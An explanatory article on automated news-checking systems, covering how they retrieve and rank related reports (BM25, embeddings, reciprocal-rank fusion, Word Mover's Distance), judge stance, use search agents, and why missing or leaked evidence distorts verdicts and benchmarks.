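# Automated systems that find and summarise other reports of a news story, and how well they help readers judge it

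## What do these systems do, and where did the idea come from?

A news-checking system is a computer program that helps a reader decide whether a news item is true. The reader submits an article, a headline or a social media post. The program searches the web, or a fixed collection of articles, for other accounts of the same story and summarises them, with links. An automatic fact-checker runs the same search but also gives a verdict, such as "true" or "false". Researchers built early versions of both in 2017, when people were worried about false stories from the 2016 US presidential election. General AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, now do much the same job for anyone who types a question.

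### One story, from link to decision

In September 2017 the *New York Post* ran the headline "Gatorade banned and fined $300k for bad-mouthing water". It reads like a joke, so a careful reader might want to check it. Gupta, Beckh and colleagues (2021) used it in *Supporting verification of news articles with automated search for semantically similar articles* to demonstrate a news-matching program from the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. A present-day system would handle it roughly as follows.

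After the reader pastes the link, the program downloads the page and keeps only the headline, text and date. It then extracts the claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. This headline contains at least three: somebody fined Gatorade, the fine was $300,000, and the offence was disparaging water. Any one of these could be false while the others are true. The word "banned" is harder to turn into a claim because the headline omits who banned what.

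The next step is retrieval, which means searching a collection or the web for texts that bear on a claim and ranking them. A query such as "Gatorade fine water" would return drink reviews, adverts and copies of the *Post*'s own article along with anything useful, so the program filters out pages on other subjects and may also drop outlets with a poor record. The remaining texts are the related reports, which are other published accounts of the same event or claim. In the Fraunhofer demonstration, the program searched six news outlets and found a CNN article from the same period.

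A related report can still disagree with the story. Its stance on a claim is whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the story says Gatorade was fined $300,000, and another outlet reports that the company agreed to pay that amount in a settlement. The second report would support the figure but cast doubt on the word "fined". A page about the history of sports drinks would neither support nor contradict the claim.

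Most current systems use a language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text, to read the reports and write a summary or an answer. For the Gatorade story, it might write three sentences, each with a link to a report, on where the outlets' accounts agree and differ. The reader looks at these, opens a report or two if the story seems worth checking, and reaches a verdict. A verdict is the label that a reader or a program gives a claim, such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence.

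How well that last step goes depends on discernment and over-reliance, which are easy to confuse with general scepticism. Discernment is how much more a reader believes true items than false ones. If 60 in 100 readers believe a typical true story and 30 believe a typical false one, discernment is 30 points. A warning about fake news might lower those numbers to 50 and 20. Fewer people would then believe false stories, but discernment would still be 30 points. Over-reliance is following a system's output when it is wrong, for example by repeating an inaccurate summary of the CNN article.

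The difference between discernment and suspicion matters in practice because people doubt many true claims. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected requests on X in which users asked Grok whether a post was accurate. Of the 19,042 posts that received a clear answer, Grok rated 51.4% true. Some of those ratings will be mistaken, but a second AI model with web search agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones in the part of a sample it could resolve. A system that only made users warier would serve them badly on about half of these posts.

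### Where the program stops

All these systems find related reports, but they differ in what they do with them. The simplest list the reports, as Facebook's Related Articles feature did by placing other coverage beneath a link. Others summarise the reports, or explain the background to a claim, as fact-checking briefs do with short questions and answers. Summaries save the reader time but can misstate what the reports contain. Automatic fact-checkers also give a verdict, which takes the reader the least effort but requires the most trust.

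These kinds of system overlap in everyday use. Someone who asks Grok whether a post is true gets a verdict and usually some explanation, but often not the reports behind it. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. Without a named source or link, a reader has to accept the answer, ignore it or search for the reports themselves.

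All three designs differ from an older family of programs, which classify articles as genuine or fake without looking for other accounts of the event, and so give the reader a label with nothing to check it against. Some of these classifiers judge the writing style, on the theory that invented stories are written in a recognisable way. Others judge how a story spreads, using who shares or likes a post and how fast it travels. Gupta and colleagues list both methods alongside two others, rating the publisher and comparing the article with known facts. Their own program combines the last two. A style classifier might mark the Gatorade story as fake because its headline sounds like parody, yet accept a completely invented story written in the flat prose of a news agency. A classifier that relies on spread can't judge a story until people have started sharing it.

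### Two systems from 2017

In *Related Fact Checks* (2018), Guha, working at a high school in Palo Alto, California, described an early service that gave readers evidence about an article without ruling on it. Articles with false claims do not link to the fact-checks that debunk them, and fact-checkers cannot link to every copy of a story as it spreads. Guha's browser extension supplied those links. When a reader clicked an "F" beside the address bar, it compared the open article with 5,350 fact-checks from 45 sites. These sites used ClaimReview, a standard markup in which fact-checkers record the claim they reviewed and their ruling on it.

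For a story headed "Feds plan to force vaccinations", the service returned three pages from the fact-checking site Snopes. One was about a proposed government rule on detaining people for vaccination. The other two were about a vaccine against the virus HPV, as was another story from the same website that the service listed underneath. The service showed fact-checks of related stories deliberately. Inventing a story takes much less work than checking one, so most false stories never get a fact-check of their own. Guha noticed that false stories cluster around a few recurring themes, such as the supposed dangers of vaccines, and reasoned that readers who see debunked stories on the same theme will read the new one more critically.

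The program ranked fact-checks by adding four similarity scores, which measure how close two texts are in wording or subject. The scores compared titles, full texts, general topics, and 18 topics that Guha had picked by hand as themes of false news. The program hid any fact-check whose total fell below a cut-off, because readers who saw irrelevant results would learn to stop clicking. Guha then judged the results for 100 articles. Of the fact-checks shown, 23% addressed the article's own claim, 41% addressed its theme and 35% were irrelevant. When a fact-check of the article's claim existed, the service found at least one 88% of the time.

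The search engine performed respectably, though its list was noisy and the test was easier than ordinary use. Guha had gathered the articles by searching for claims that fact-checkers had already reviewed, whereas most web pages have no matching fact-check. The thematic results could also mislead readers, who could easily see ten false stories about vaccines and wrongly conclude that an eleventh is false. Fact-check collections add to this risk because fact-checkers mostly publish debunkings. Wack and Warren cite a count in which "True" and "Mostly True" made up 11% of verdicts at PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, and 29% at Snopes. Guha's evaluation involved no readers, so it doesn't show whether the list helped anyone judge the articles better.

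Other researchers wanted the program to judge the claim itself. *ClaimVerif*, an automatic fact-checker by Zhi, Sun and colleagues (2017), took a typed claim and returned a verdict, a confidence figure and the passages behind the verdict. It searched Google for the claim, cut the resulting pages into three-sentence snippets and kept those whose similarity to the claim passed a threshold. A first classifier, trained on Snopes articles, scored how strongly each snippet supported or refuted the claim. A second classifier scored whole articles using their strongest snippets and wording that signals certainty or hedging.

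The program reached its verdict by a weighted vote. For each label, true and false, it multiplied every article's score by the reliability of its website and added up the products. The label with the larger total won. Most sites had a reliability of 1, but articles from sites that scored below 10 on Web of Trust, a service that collects ratings of websites, counted for a small fraction of that. The confidence figure was the winning label's share of the combined total.

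Without the website check, the top evidence returned for the claim that President Obama had ordered the removal of "under God" from the Pledge of Allegiance came from abcnews.com.co, a hoax site with an address made to resemble that of ABC News. With the check, the system called the claim fake with 57% confidence. It called another claim, that packaged salads may contain *E. coli* bacteria, true with 61% confidence. In both cases the losing side still held about two fifths of the weighted score, even though the Obama claim was baseless. ClaimVerif's verdicts were right on 85% of 105 test claims, against 81% for an earlier method. A query took between 10 and 80 seconds.

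### Why leave the decision to the reader?

Automatic verdicts were already possible in 2017, so designers who left them out did so by choice, and they have defended that choice on several grounds. Gupta and colleagues argue that people will accept a system without verdicts more readily because it does not censor articles by blocking them or labelling them as forbidden. This argument is fair but limited, because someone still has to decide which outlets count as reliable, and a reader who distrusts all six outlets on offer will not feel that the decision is theirs.

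They also expect the approach to cope better with new topics. A classifier learns from past false stories, so its accuracy can fall when subjects and vocabulary change. A program that compares an article with other coverage needs no such examples, so a new subject should not make it less accurate. But it does depend on other coverage, which is a weakness in the first hours of a story, when readers may most want help.

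In the most ambitious argument, Gupta and colleagues hold that strengthening people's own ability to assess false news is the most lasting defence against it, and that providing evidence does this better than removing content. If they are right, readers who use such a system should become better judges of news, perhaps even of stories they meet without it. The Fraunhofer team had tried its prototype only on a small set of articles, which does not test this prediction about readers. The studies Guha cites on this point show only that voters gradually change their opinions when they meet the facts.

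Guha's own reason is that many stories do not fit into "true" or "fake". In a 2017 interview President Trump claimed that Korea used to be part of China. Several sites called this false, while the *Washington Post* found it incomplete and not wholly wrong. PolitiFact uses six grades for such cases and the *Post* uses five. Guha added that no program of the time had the common sense to reproduce a fact-checker's subtlety. That is out of date, since a current language model can explain in a paragraph why a claim is half right. Guha's first point still holds, because a one-word verdict loses that detail however capable the program is.

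### Who uses them now

Many people now ask AI chatbots whether a claim is true. Renault and colleagues (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok or Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. *Grok in the Wild* (2026), which sorted three months of Grok interactions by purpose, reports a higher share of 21.7%. The two studies covered different material and probably defined fact-checking differently.

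Surveys give a better idea of how common the habit is outside one social network. In 2025 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, asked people in dozens of countries where they would go to check news they suspected was false. About 38% named a news source they trust, 14% social media and 9% an AI chatbot, Press Gazette reported. Adults under 35 were much more likely than older adults to name chatbots, according to the institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*.

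A year later, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reported that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% worldwide. Use doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain, but the Reuters Institute recorded no increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, or about three in every hundred adults.

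Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots to check political claims vary with the question asked. In an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 71% of those users, or about 6% of all adults, checked the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere. *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a Verasight poll of 1,000 adults in March, found that 24% use chatbots to fact-check things they saw online or heard from someone. Verasight asked about politics in general and Pew about one set of elections, which may explain much of the gap.

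In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Much of the difference is because only 9% of respondents in those countries use chatbots for news at all. A little under half of those users therefore report clicking through regularly, though people tend to overstate good habits in surveys. The other users judge the story mainly from what the chatbot wrote.

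## How does a system find other reports of the same story?

A news-checking system can only summarise the reports its search finds. Mistakes in the search are hard to repair, because ranking the results cannot recover an article that the search missed.

### From a web page to a search query

A news page holds menus, adverts and links to other stories as well as the article. The Fraunhofer system extracts the article with Newspaper3k, a free software library that returns its title, authors, publication date and text. The library did not suit every site, so Gupta and colleagues wrote their own extractors for the rest. The system then picks out keywords and the names of people, organisations and places. Names are especially useful because they narrow the search to one event, and the date lets the system look for coverage from the same few days.

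Many systems next split the text into separate claims, which are easier to search for. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports both a new economic stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%. Few articles will cover both, so a search for the whole sentence works badly, but a search for each claim should find plenty.

According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), every extracted claim must be true if the article is true, and together the claims must cover everything in the article that someone could check. It is less clear how finely to split a sentence. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim for each state, but it could also be split further into claims such as "California exists", which nobody needs to check. Several earlier studies found that finer splitting does not consistently improve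 fact-checking. One likely reason is that short claims lose their context. For example, "The rate fell to 3.8%" is useless as a query without the country and the month.

The simplest query is the headline or a few of its keywords. A language model can also turn the headline into a question. *VERITAS-NLI* (Shah, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned "India wins 2023 ICC Men's Cricket World Cup" into "Who won the 2023 ICC Men's Cricket World Cup?" Australia won that tournament. Because the question doesn't name a winner, a good answer will name Australia, whereas searching for the headline may favour pages that contain the words "India wins".

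Professional fact-checkers usually run several searches on different aspects of a claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) imitates them by having a language model reconstruct the searches behind an old fact-check from its published explanation. That works for building a test collection, but a new story has no such explanation. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) instead uses a language model to write several questions about each claim, from different angles and in the style people use in search engines.

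Some of those searches should concern the publisher. Skilled readers quickly leave an article to find out who runs the site, trace the article's claims to their origin and compare other outlets' coverage. This is called lateral reading. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 contest for programs that support lateral reading, held at TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. Entrants had to produce questions worth investigating and a cited summary with no true-or-false label. The entry by Alwasiak, Nnolim and colleagues generated critical questions about each article, filtered them and expanded them into fuller queries before searching.

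### Choosing where and when to search

A program can search a news index, which covers only news outlets, or the open web. A news index is easier to filter by date and publisher. The open web also includes court documents, company statements and fact-checks, but it has far more irrelevant pages and copies of the original story.

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *LIVENEWSBENCH*, built a collection of news articles using the usual filters. They had a language model turn each of Wikipedia's daily summaries of current events into a query. They accepted only results from a list of about 100 outlets, dated from three days before the event to eleven days after it. Some of these articles still concerned other events, so a language model compared each one with the summary and discarded the mismatches. This left an average of 5.3 articles per event.

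Limiting a search by date works better for collecting fresh news than for checking a story. Old stories often circulate again as new ones, and a two-week window would miss the original report from years ago. It would also miss a correction that an outlet published a month after the story.

### Ranking by words and by meaning

Search engines commonly rank by keywords with a formula called BM25. An article earns points for each query word it contains:

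$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *f* is the number of times the word *t* appears in article *D*, |*D*| is the article's length and *L* is the average length in the collection. The factor idf is larger for rarer words. The constant *k*₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits how much repeating a word raises the score. The constant *b*, usually between 0.5 and 0.8, lowers the score of long articles because they contain more words of every kind.

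Suppose that one article in 1,000 mentions Gatorade and one in 10 mentions water. If idf is the natural logarithm of 1,000 and of 10, "Gatorade" has a weight of 6.9 and "water" 2.3. With *k*₁ at 1.5, an article of average length that names Gatorade once scores 6.9 × 1/2.5, or 2.8. An article of the same length about swimming pools that mentions water ten times scores lower, at 2.3 × 10/11.5, or 2.0.

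BM25 can't match different words with the same meaning. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "The President greets the press in Chicago" and another about Obama speaking to the media in Illinois. The two sentences share only "the" and "in", which search programs usually ignore, so a query made from one would give the other a score of zero.

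Embeddings solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model assigns to a word or a text so that items with similar meanings receive similar lists. The program embeds the query and every article, then ranks the articles by the angle between their lists and the query's, with smaller angles scoring higher. But a story about a different company and a different fine can also score well, because its subject is almost the same. BM25 works best on exact names and figures.

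Many systems therefore run both methods and merge the rankings. They can't simply add the scores, since a BM25 score might be 14 and an embedding score never exceeds 1. Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids the difficulty by using only each article's position in each list. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, gave the formula:

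$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r\in R}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

*R* is the set of rankings and *k* is a constant, usually 60. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an article that BM25 ranks third and the embedding method ranks seventh. Its score is 1/63 + 1/67, or 0.0308. An article at the top of both lists scores 1/61 + 1/61, or 0.0328. An article that tops one list and is missing from the other gets 0.0164, so fusion favours the article that both methods rate fairly well. The constant causes this, because if *k* were 0, the article at the top of one list would score 1 and the article ranked third and seventh would score 0.48.

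Cormack and colleagues tested the method on rankings from several TREC contests and from 30 versions of one search engine. On a standard measure of how close to the top the relevant documents appear, it beat the best single ranking by 4% to 5% on average. Any value of *k* between 10 and 100 gave almost the same result. The method is still commonly used. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a program that looks for the scientific paper behind a social media post by merging the top 100 results from BM25 with the top 100 from an embedding model.

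A slower model, called a reranker, often reorders the merged list. An embedding model processes the query and the article separately, so the program can embed millions of articles in advance. A reranker processes the claim and one candidate together, which lets it assess how they relate, but it must run again for every pair. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) rerank the top 40 passages from the merged list and pass at most eight to the language model that judges the claim. They care more about having the right passage among the eight than about its exact rank.

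### The Fraunhofer system step by step

The 2021 Fraunhofer system uses simpler parts. It turns the article's keywords and names into a Google News query, with filters for date, language and location. The reader chooses which of six outlets to search, and Google News returns ten links from each, so a full search yields up to 60 articles. The program downloads them, removes common words and symbols, and measures how much each article differs from the one the reader submitted.

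The measure is Word Mover's Distance, which Kusner and colleagues introduced. It treats the words of one text as piles of earth and the words of the other as holes, and finds the cheapest way to fill the holes. Moving a word to a close synonym costs little and moving it to an unrelated word costs a lot:

$$\text{WMD}(A,B)=\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\delta(i,j)\quad\text{where}\quad\sum_j T_{ij}=d_{A,i}\ \text{ and }\ \sum_i T_{ij}=d_{B,j}$$

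The term δ(*i*, *j*) is the straight-line distance between the embeddings of words *i* and *j*. *d* is a word's share of its text, so each word in a four-word text has a share of 0.25. *T* records how much of each word in *A* moves to each word in *B*. The two conditions ensure that each word in *A* sends out its whole share and each word in *B* receives exactly its share.

Kusner and colleagues calculated a distance of 1.07 between a sentence about the President and the press in Chicago and one about Obama in Illinois. The distance from the Chicago sentence to "The band gave a concert in Japan" was 1.63. Counting shared words would not show which is closer, because neither shares a word with the Chicago sentence once the program drops "the" and "in".

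The exact distance is slow to calculate for long texts, so the Fraunhofer program uses a quicker approximation to find the five closest articles and calculates the exact distance only for those. It shows the reader any of the five whose distance is below a threshold, and if there are none, it warns that the article is potentially fake.

Gupta and colleagues set the threshold by looking at the distances for "a couple of articles". Their small trial of the prototype produced no accuracy figure, and they left systematic testing for later. The threshold may therefore be too strict for some subjects and too loose for others. It also depends on the word embeddings, so it has to be set again if someone replaces them, for instance to check news in another language.

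New words are also a problem because the embeddings come from a fixed body of text, so a name that first appeared in the news last week has no position in them. The team tried a second kind of embedding, fastText, which builds a word's position partly from fragments of its spelling. They also began collecting articles from major outlets every hour so they could update the embeddings often.

Keeping only five articles can also hide disagreement between outlets. The articles with the smallest distances are those worded most like the original. If five outlets print the same news agency text, their copies will take all five places, leaving out a sixth outlet that investigated the story and reached another conclusion. The reader would then see five reports that appear to confirm the story but all come from one source.

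### Why similar reports can disagree

The Fraunhofer team counted any article below the threshold as supporting evidence. A short example with invented distances shows why this was a mistake. The reader submits "Mayor resigns", and the word "resigns" is 0.6 from "quits" and 0.3 from "resigning". "Denies" and "vote" are each 0.9 from both "mayor" and "resigns". "Opens" is 1.0 from "resigns", and all other pairs of different words, including "bakery" and "mayor", are 1.2 apart.

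| Other headline | Cheapest way to move the words | Distance | Agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor quits | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.6 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Mayor denies resigning | ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.9 | 0.40 | No |
| Mayor quits after vote | ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 0.9 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Bakery opens | ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.0 | 1.10 | Different story |

Any threshold between 0.5 and 1.1 removes the bakery headline and keeps the three headlines about the mayor. But no threshold can remove the denial and keep both agreeing headlines, because the denial's distance falls between theirs. The distance shows that the reports concern the same subject, but not which side they take.

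The problem is worse with whole articles, because a report of the denial will repeat the mayor's name, the town, the scandal and probably the original allegation, and one word such as "denies" has little effect among several hundred. The measure also ignores word order, so the distance between "Mayor sues company" and "Company sues mayor" is zero.

Embeddings of whole sentences take account of word order, but their similarity scores measure closeness of meaning, and a claim and its denial are close in meaning. A system that searches by similarity therefore needs a separate step to check whether each report supports or disputes the claim, or it may list a denial as confirmation.

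### Working out what each report says about the claim

A natural language inference model can supply the stance. It reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the premise as supporting the hypothesis (entailment), contradicting it or neutral. If the hypothesis is "Mayor resigns", the model should label "Mayor quits" as entailment and "Bakery opens" as neutral. It will probably label "Mayor denies resigning" as a contradiction, although that headline reports only what the mayor said. The mayor may have denied it on Monday and resigned on Tuesday, so a system should compare the dates before presenting the two reports as conflicting.

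In VERITAS-NLI, Shah and colleagues use the submitted headline as the hypothesis and text from a Google search as the premise. Their best inference model, SummaC, splits the retrieved text into sentences, compares each with the headline and scores the headline by its strongest match, so one relevant sentence in a long article can decide the result. The program is an automatic fact-checker that gives a verdict of true or false. A news-checking system could run the same comparison but show the reader each report's label instead.

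Shah and colleagues compared four ways of gathering the text, all judged here by the same version of SummaC:

| Text the program gathered | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Articles found by searching for the headline | 84.3% | 7.0 seconds |
| Google's answer box and "People Also Ask" entries | 77.6% | 6.2 seconds |
| Answer to a question written by the Mistral language model | 75.8% | 4.2 seconds |
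| Answer to a question written by the smaller Phi-3 model | 70.9% | 2.9 seconds |

The plain headline search did best. The question methods mostly collected short answers, which sometimes held too little to settle the claim, and a poorly chosen question led to the wrong text. They got some headlines right that the article method got wrong, but made more mistakes overall. Splitting the text into sentences also helped, since FactCC, another inference model, judged the retrieved articles as a whole and reached only 78.0%.

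The test used 346 headlines from established outlets in 2024 and 346 false versions that a language model made by negating them or changing their names and numbers. Classifiers trained on about 12,800 older PolitiFact claims scored roughly 50% on these headlines, no better than guessing. This supports Gupta and colleagues' view that such classifiers do poorly on new subjects, although almost any method that judges wording alone would fail on a headline with one altered number.

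The 84.3% probably overstates how well the program would do with ordinary false news. Every false headline in the test was an altered true one, so an accurate report of the event was available online. The program also searched the outlets that had supplied the true headlines, so it could often have found the article a headline came from. Many hoaxes describe events that never happened, so there is no accurate report to find. Shah and colleagues also set SummaC's cut-off using a fifth of the test headlines, which may have raised its score slightly.

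A general language model can do the same job in more detail. The model that Pavlíček and colleagues use reads a claim with its eight passages and gives each passage a stance and a confidence score. It also lists the passages it used, estimates how much of the claim they cover and writes a short justification. A reader could see that two outlets confirm a resignation, one quotes a denial and none explains why the person resigned.

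### Search agents

The systems described so far choose their queries in advance. Current AI assistants are often search agents, in which a language model reads the first results and then decides whether to search again, open a page or answer. This helps when a second query depends on the answer to the first. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example of an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". One passage names the founder as Mira, another gives Mira's birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single search may miss it.

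An agent can reach that passage in several ways. It can read the first results and search only for the missing fact, in this case which country Alder is in. It can write a list of questions at the start and follow up those still unanswered. Or it can plan the questions in order and insert each answer into the next query, so that the answer to "Who founded Acme?" supplies the name needed for "Where was Mira born?" With the last method, a wrong first answer misdirects every later search. Pavlíček and colleagues reduce this risk by having the program check a quotation supporting each answer against its source. On their test claims, no kind of extra searching consistently made verdicts more accurate.

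It helps much more with detailed questions about recent news. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models on 200 questions about events in November and December 2025, each of which required more than one article to answer. In the standard test, a model could make five searches and open five pages. Each search returned ten results with a title, a link and a snippet (a short extract from the page). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models as the search limit rose.

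| Model | No search | 1 search | 3 searches | 5 searches | 7 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 48.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 53.5 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 29.5 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.5 |

Without search, the models could rely only on their training and on guesswork. For example, GPT-5.2 correctly guessed that the CIA had struck a dock in Venezuela, based on the agency's long record of covert operations. Most of the benefit of searching came within the first three searches. After that, the scores were erratic, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with seven searches than with five. Some of the low scores with one search were due more to several models ignoring the limit or sending requests in the wrong format than to missing information.

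In the standard test, accuracy ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to 84.5% for DeepSeek. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.2 rose from 74% to 90% when it used OpenAI's own search service instead of the researchers' program, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues could not see how either service worked, so they could only guess why. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but the gap between services is a reason to test a complete product rather than judge it by its model.

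The models also searched more often than they opened pages. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches and 0.6 opened pages per question, so it answered many questions from snippets alone. DeepSeek opened 2.6 pages and scored best, though GPT-4.1 reached 72.5% while opening as few pages as Gemini. Relying on snippets is risky for a news check, because a snippet might include the allegation that the mayor has resigned but end before the denial.

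## What does it mean when few or no other reports turn up?

When the Fraunhofer program finds other reports, it leaves the reader to judge the article. When it finds none, it says the article is potentially fake. This is in effect a verdict, because the reader has no reports to set against it and few people will take "potentially fake" to mean "unknown". Gupta and colleagues recognised that the message could be unfair to very recent news, which other outlets may not have covered yet, and proposed pointing this out to the reader. The message also misleads in several other cases.

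### How much an empty search proves

An empty search suggests that a story is false only if a true story would probably have produced a match. Suppose, for illustration, that one story in five is false, and that 5% of false stories get matching coverage, for instance because a second outlet falls for the hoax. Of 1,000 stories, 200 would be false, and 190 of those would have no match.

A day after publication, other outlets have covered 90% of the 800 true stories, which leaves 80 without a match. Of the 270 unmatched stories, 190 (70%) are false. An hour after publication, other outlets have covered only 30% of the true stories, so 560 have no match. Of the 750 unmatched stories, 190 (25%) are false, which is only slightly more than the 20% chance before anyone searched. The Fraunhofer program would show the same message in both cases.

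The general formula is

$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{no match})=\frac{p\,(1-c_F)}{p\,(1-c_F)+(1-p)(1-c_T)}$$

where *p* is the share of stories that are false, and *c*<sub>F</sub> and *c*<sub>T</sub> are the shares of false and true stories that have a match.

Real coverage is often far below 90%. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) grouped by event the 2.5 million items that 86 French news outlets put online in 2013. Only 33.4% belonged to an event with more than ten articles from at least two outlets. Requiring fewer articles raised this to 47.2%. The share was over 50% for national newspapers, radio and television, and 20% for local newspapers. Some of the remaining items were opinion pieces or features, so these figures understate how often other outlets pick up hard news. Still, with *c*<sub>T</sub> at 20% and the other numbers unchanged, an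 unmatched story has a 23% chance of being false.

The search can also miss coverage that exists. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, checked 20 claims by hand and found that Google results for the claim and for machine-written questions held useful evidence for only nine. Questions written by people would have raised that to 16. If other outlets have covered 90% of true stories but the program finds existing coverage only seven times in ten, the chance that an unmatched story is false drops from 70% to 39%.

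Finding no other reports is much stronger evidence against a claim when there is an obvious place for the news to appear. AVeriTeC is a collection of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues told its labellers when missing evidence justified "refuted" and when it justified only "not enough evidence". To check a claim that the Reserve Bank of India had banned the ₹2,000 note, the labeller established that the bank posts all its official announcements on its website, then found no ban announced there, which was enough to refute the claim. "Shakira is Canadian" can also be refuted, because so much has been written about her that a Canadian connection would have surfaced. But the claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence was labelled "not enough evidence", because records of an earlier one might not be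 online.

A news-checking system could copy the Reserve Bank method by searching the places where records would exist if the story were true. A company's regulatory filings or a court's list of judgments can answer a question that reports from six news outlets do not.

### Why false stories attract so few denials

Often no report contradicts a false story, because nobody reports that an invented event did not happen. In 2020 a claim circulated that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Newspapers would probably have covered this if it had been true, but since it was false, they had no reason to report that the sharks would not be killed. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding that it assumed the vaccines contained squalene, an oil that comes from sharks.

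In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) examined how often professional fact-checkers have to work this way. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds programs to handle text.) They took 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes, and set aside 25 that depended on matters such as doctored images, scam pages or impersonation. For the other 75, they read the whole fact-check and recorded the main way it refuted the claim.

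| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning or document behind the claim did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that directly contradicted the claim | 20 |
| Traced the claim to an unreliable source, such as a satirical article | 14 |
| Noted that no trusted evidence supported the claim | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

Fact-checkers relied mainly on the absence of other reports in only five cases, although that absence is the only basis for the Fraunhofer message. Direct contradiction also accounted for only a minority of cases. In one, an interview transcript disproved the claim that nobody had ever asked Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor, about coronavirus.

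In the 49 cases that depended on reasoning, documents or the unreliability of a source, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. Glockner and colleagues call this the source guarantee. For example, a story about people in Holland protesting against COVID-19 measures described a real protest, but the protesters were objecting to gas extraction. An accurate report of the gas protest refutes the story only if the reader knows that both describe the same event. A program that searches for texts resembling the claim can't establish this, because picking out the gas report requires already knowing that the story changed what the protest was about.

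The sample is small and comes from two American sites, which choose claims that seem important or harmful, so the proportions may differ for ordinary news hoaxes. The conclusion that programs can't refute most such claims is also dated, because it concerned systems that matched a claim with similar text. A search agent can look for a claim's origin as well as a denial of it. A news-checking system that finds the satirical article or the tax law behind a story can show it to the reader, who may learn more from it than from five reports on the same subject.

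### Evidence from the future

Missing counter-evidence also distorts tests of automatic fact-checkers. Most tests use claims that professionals have already checked, so a web search finds the fact-check or pages repeating it. A program can then copy the answer, which isn't possible for a new story that no one has checked yet.

Glockner and colleagues say that realistic test evidence must be sufficient, meaning that a person could justify the verdict from it, and unleaked, meaning that it contains nothing that existed only after someone had checked the claim. Of the 16 collections of claims they surveyed, six used false claims that people or programs had written or altered for the collection, so contrary evidence was sure to exist. None of the other ten, which used real false claims, met both requirements.

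Glockner and colleagues looked most closely at MultiFC, which pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google results. By automatically searching for telltale web addresses and phrases, they found leaked evidence for 69.7% of its 16,244 false claims. For a claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left everything to an LGBT group, the results included a Pinterest page describing the reports as fake news. They then read the results for 100 claims where this search had found no leak. They found leaks for 32 of these, and only five had evidence against them and no leak. In 35 cases the results included other pages repeating the falsehood.

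To test whether programs exploit the leaks, a language model called BERT was trained to predict PolitiFact's rating from the search results alone, without the claim. It was right for 59% of the claims with leaked evidence and 23% of the rest. Adding the claim left the first figure unchanged and raised the second to 26%. PolitiFact has six grades, so 23% is not much better than guessing. The model had mostly learned to recognise the wording of a published debunking.

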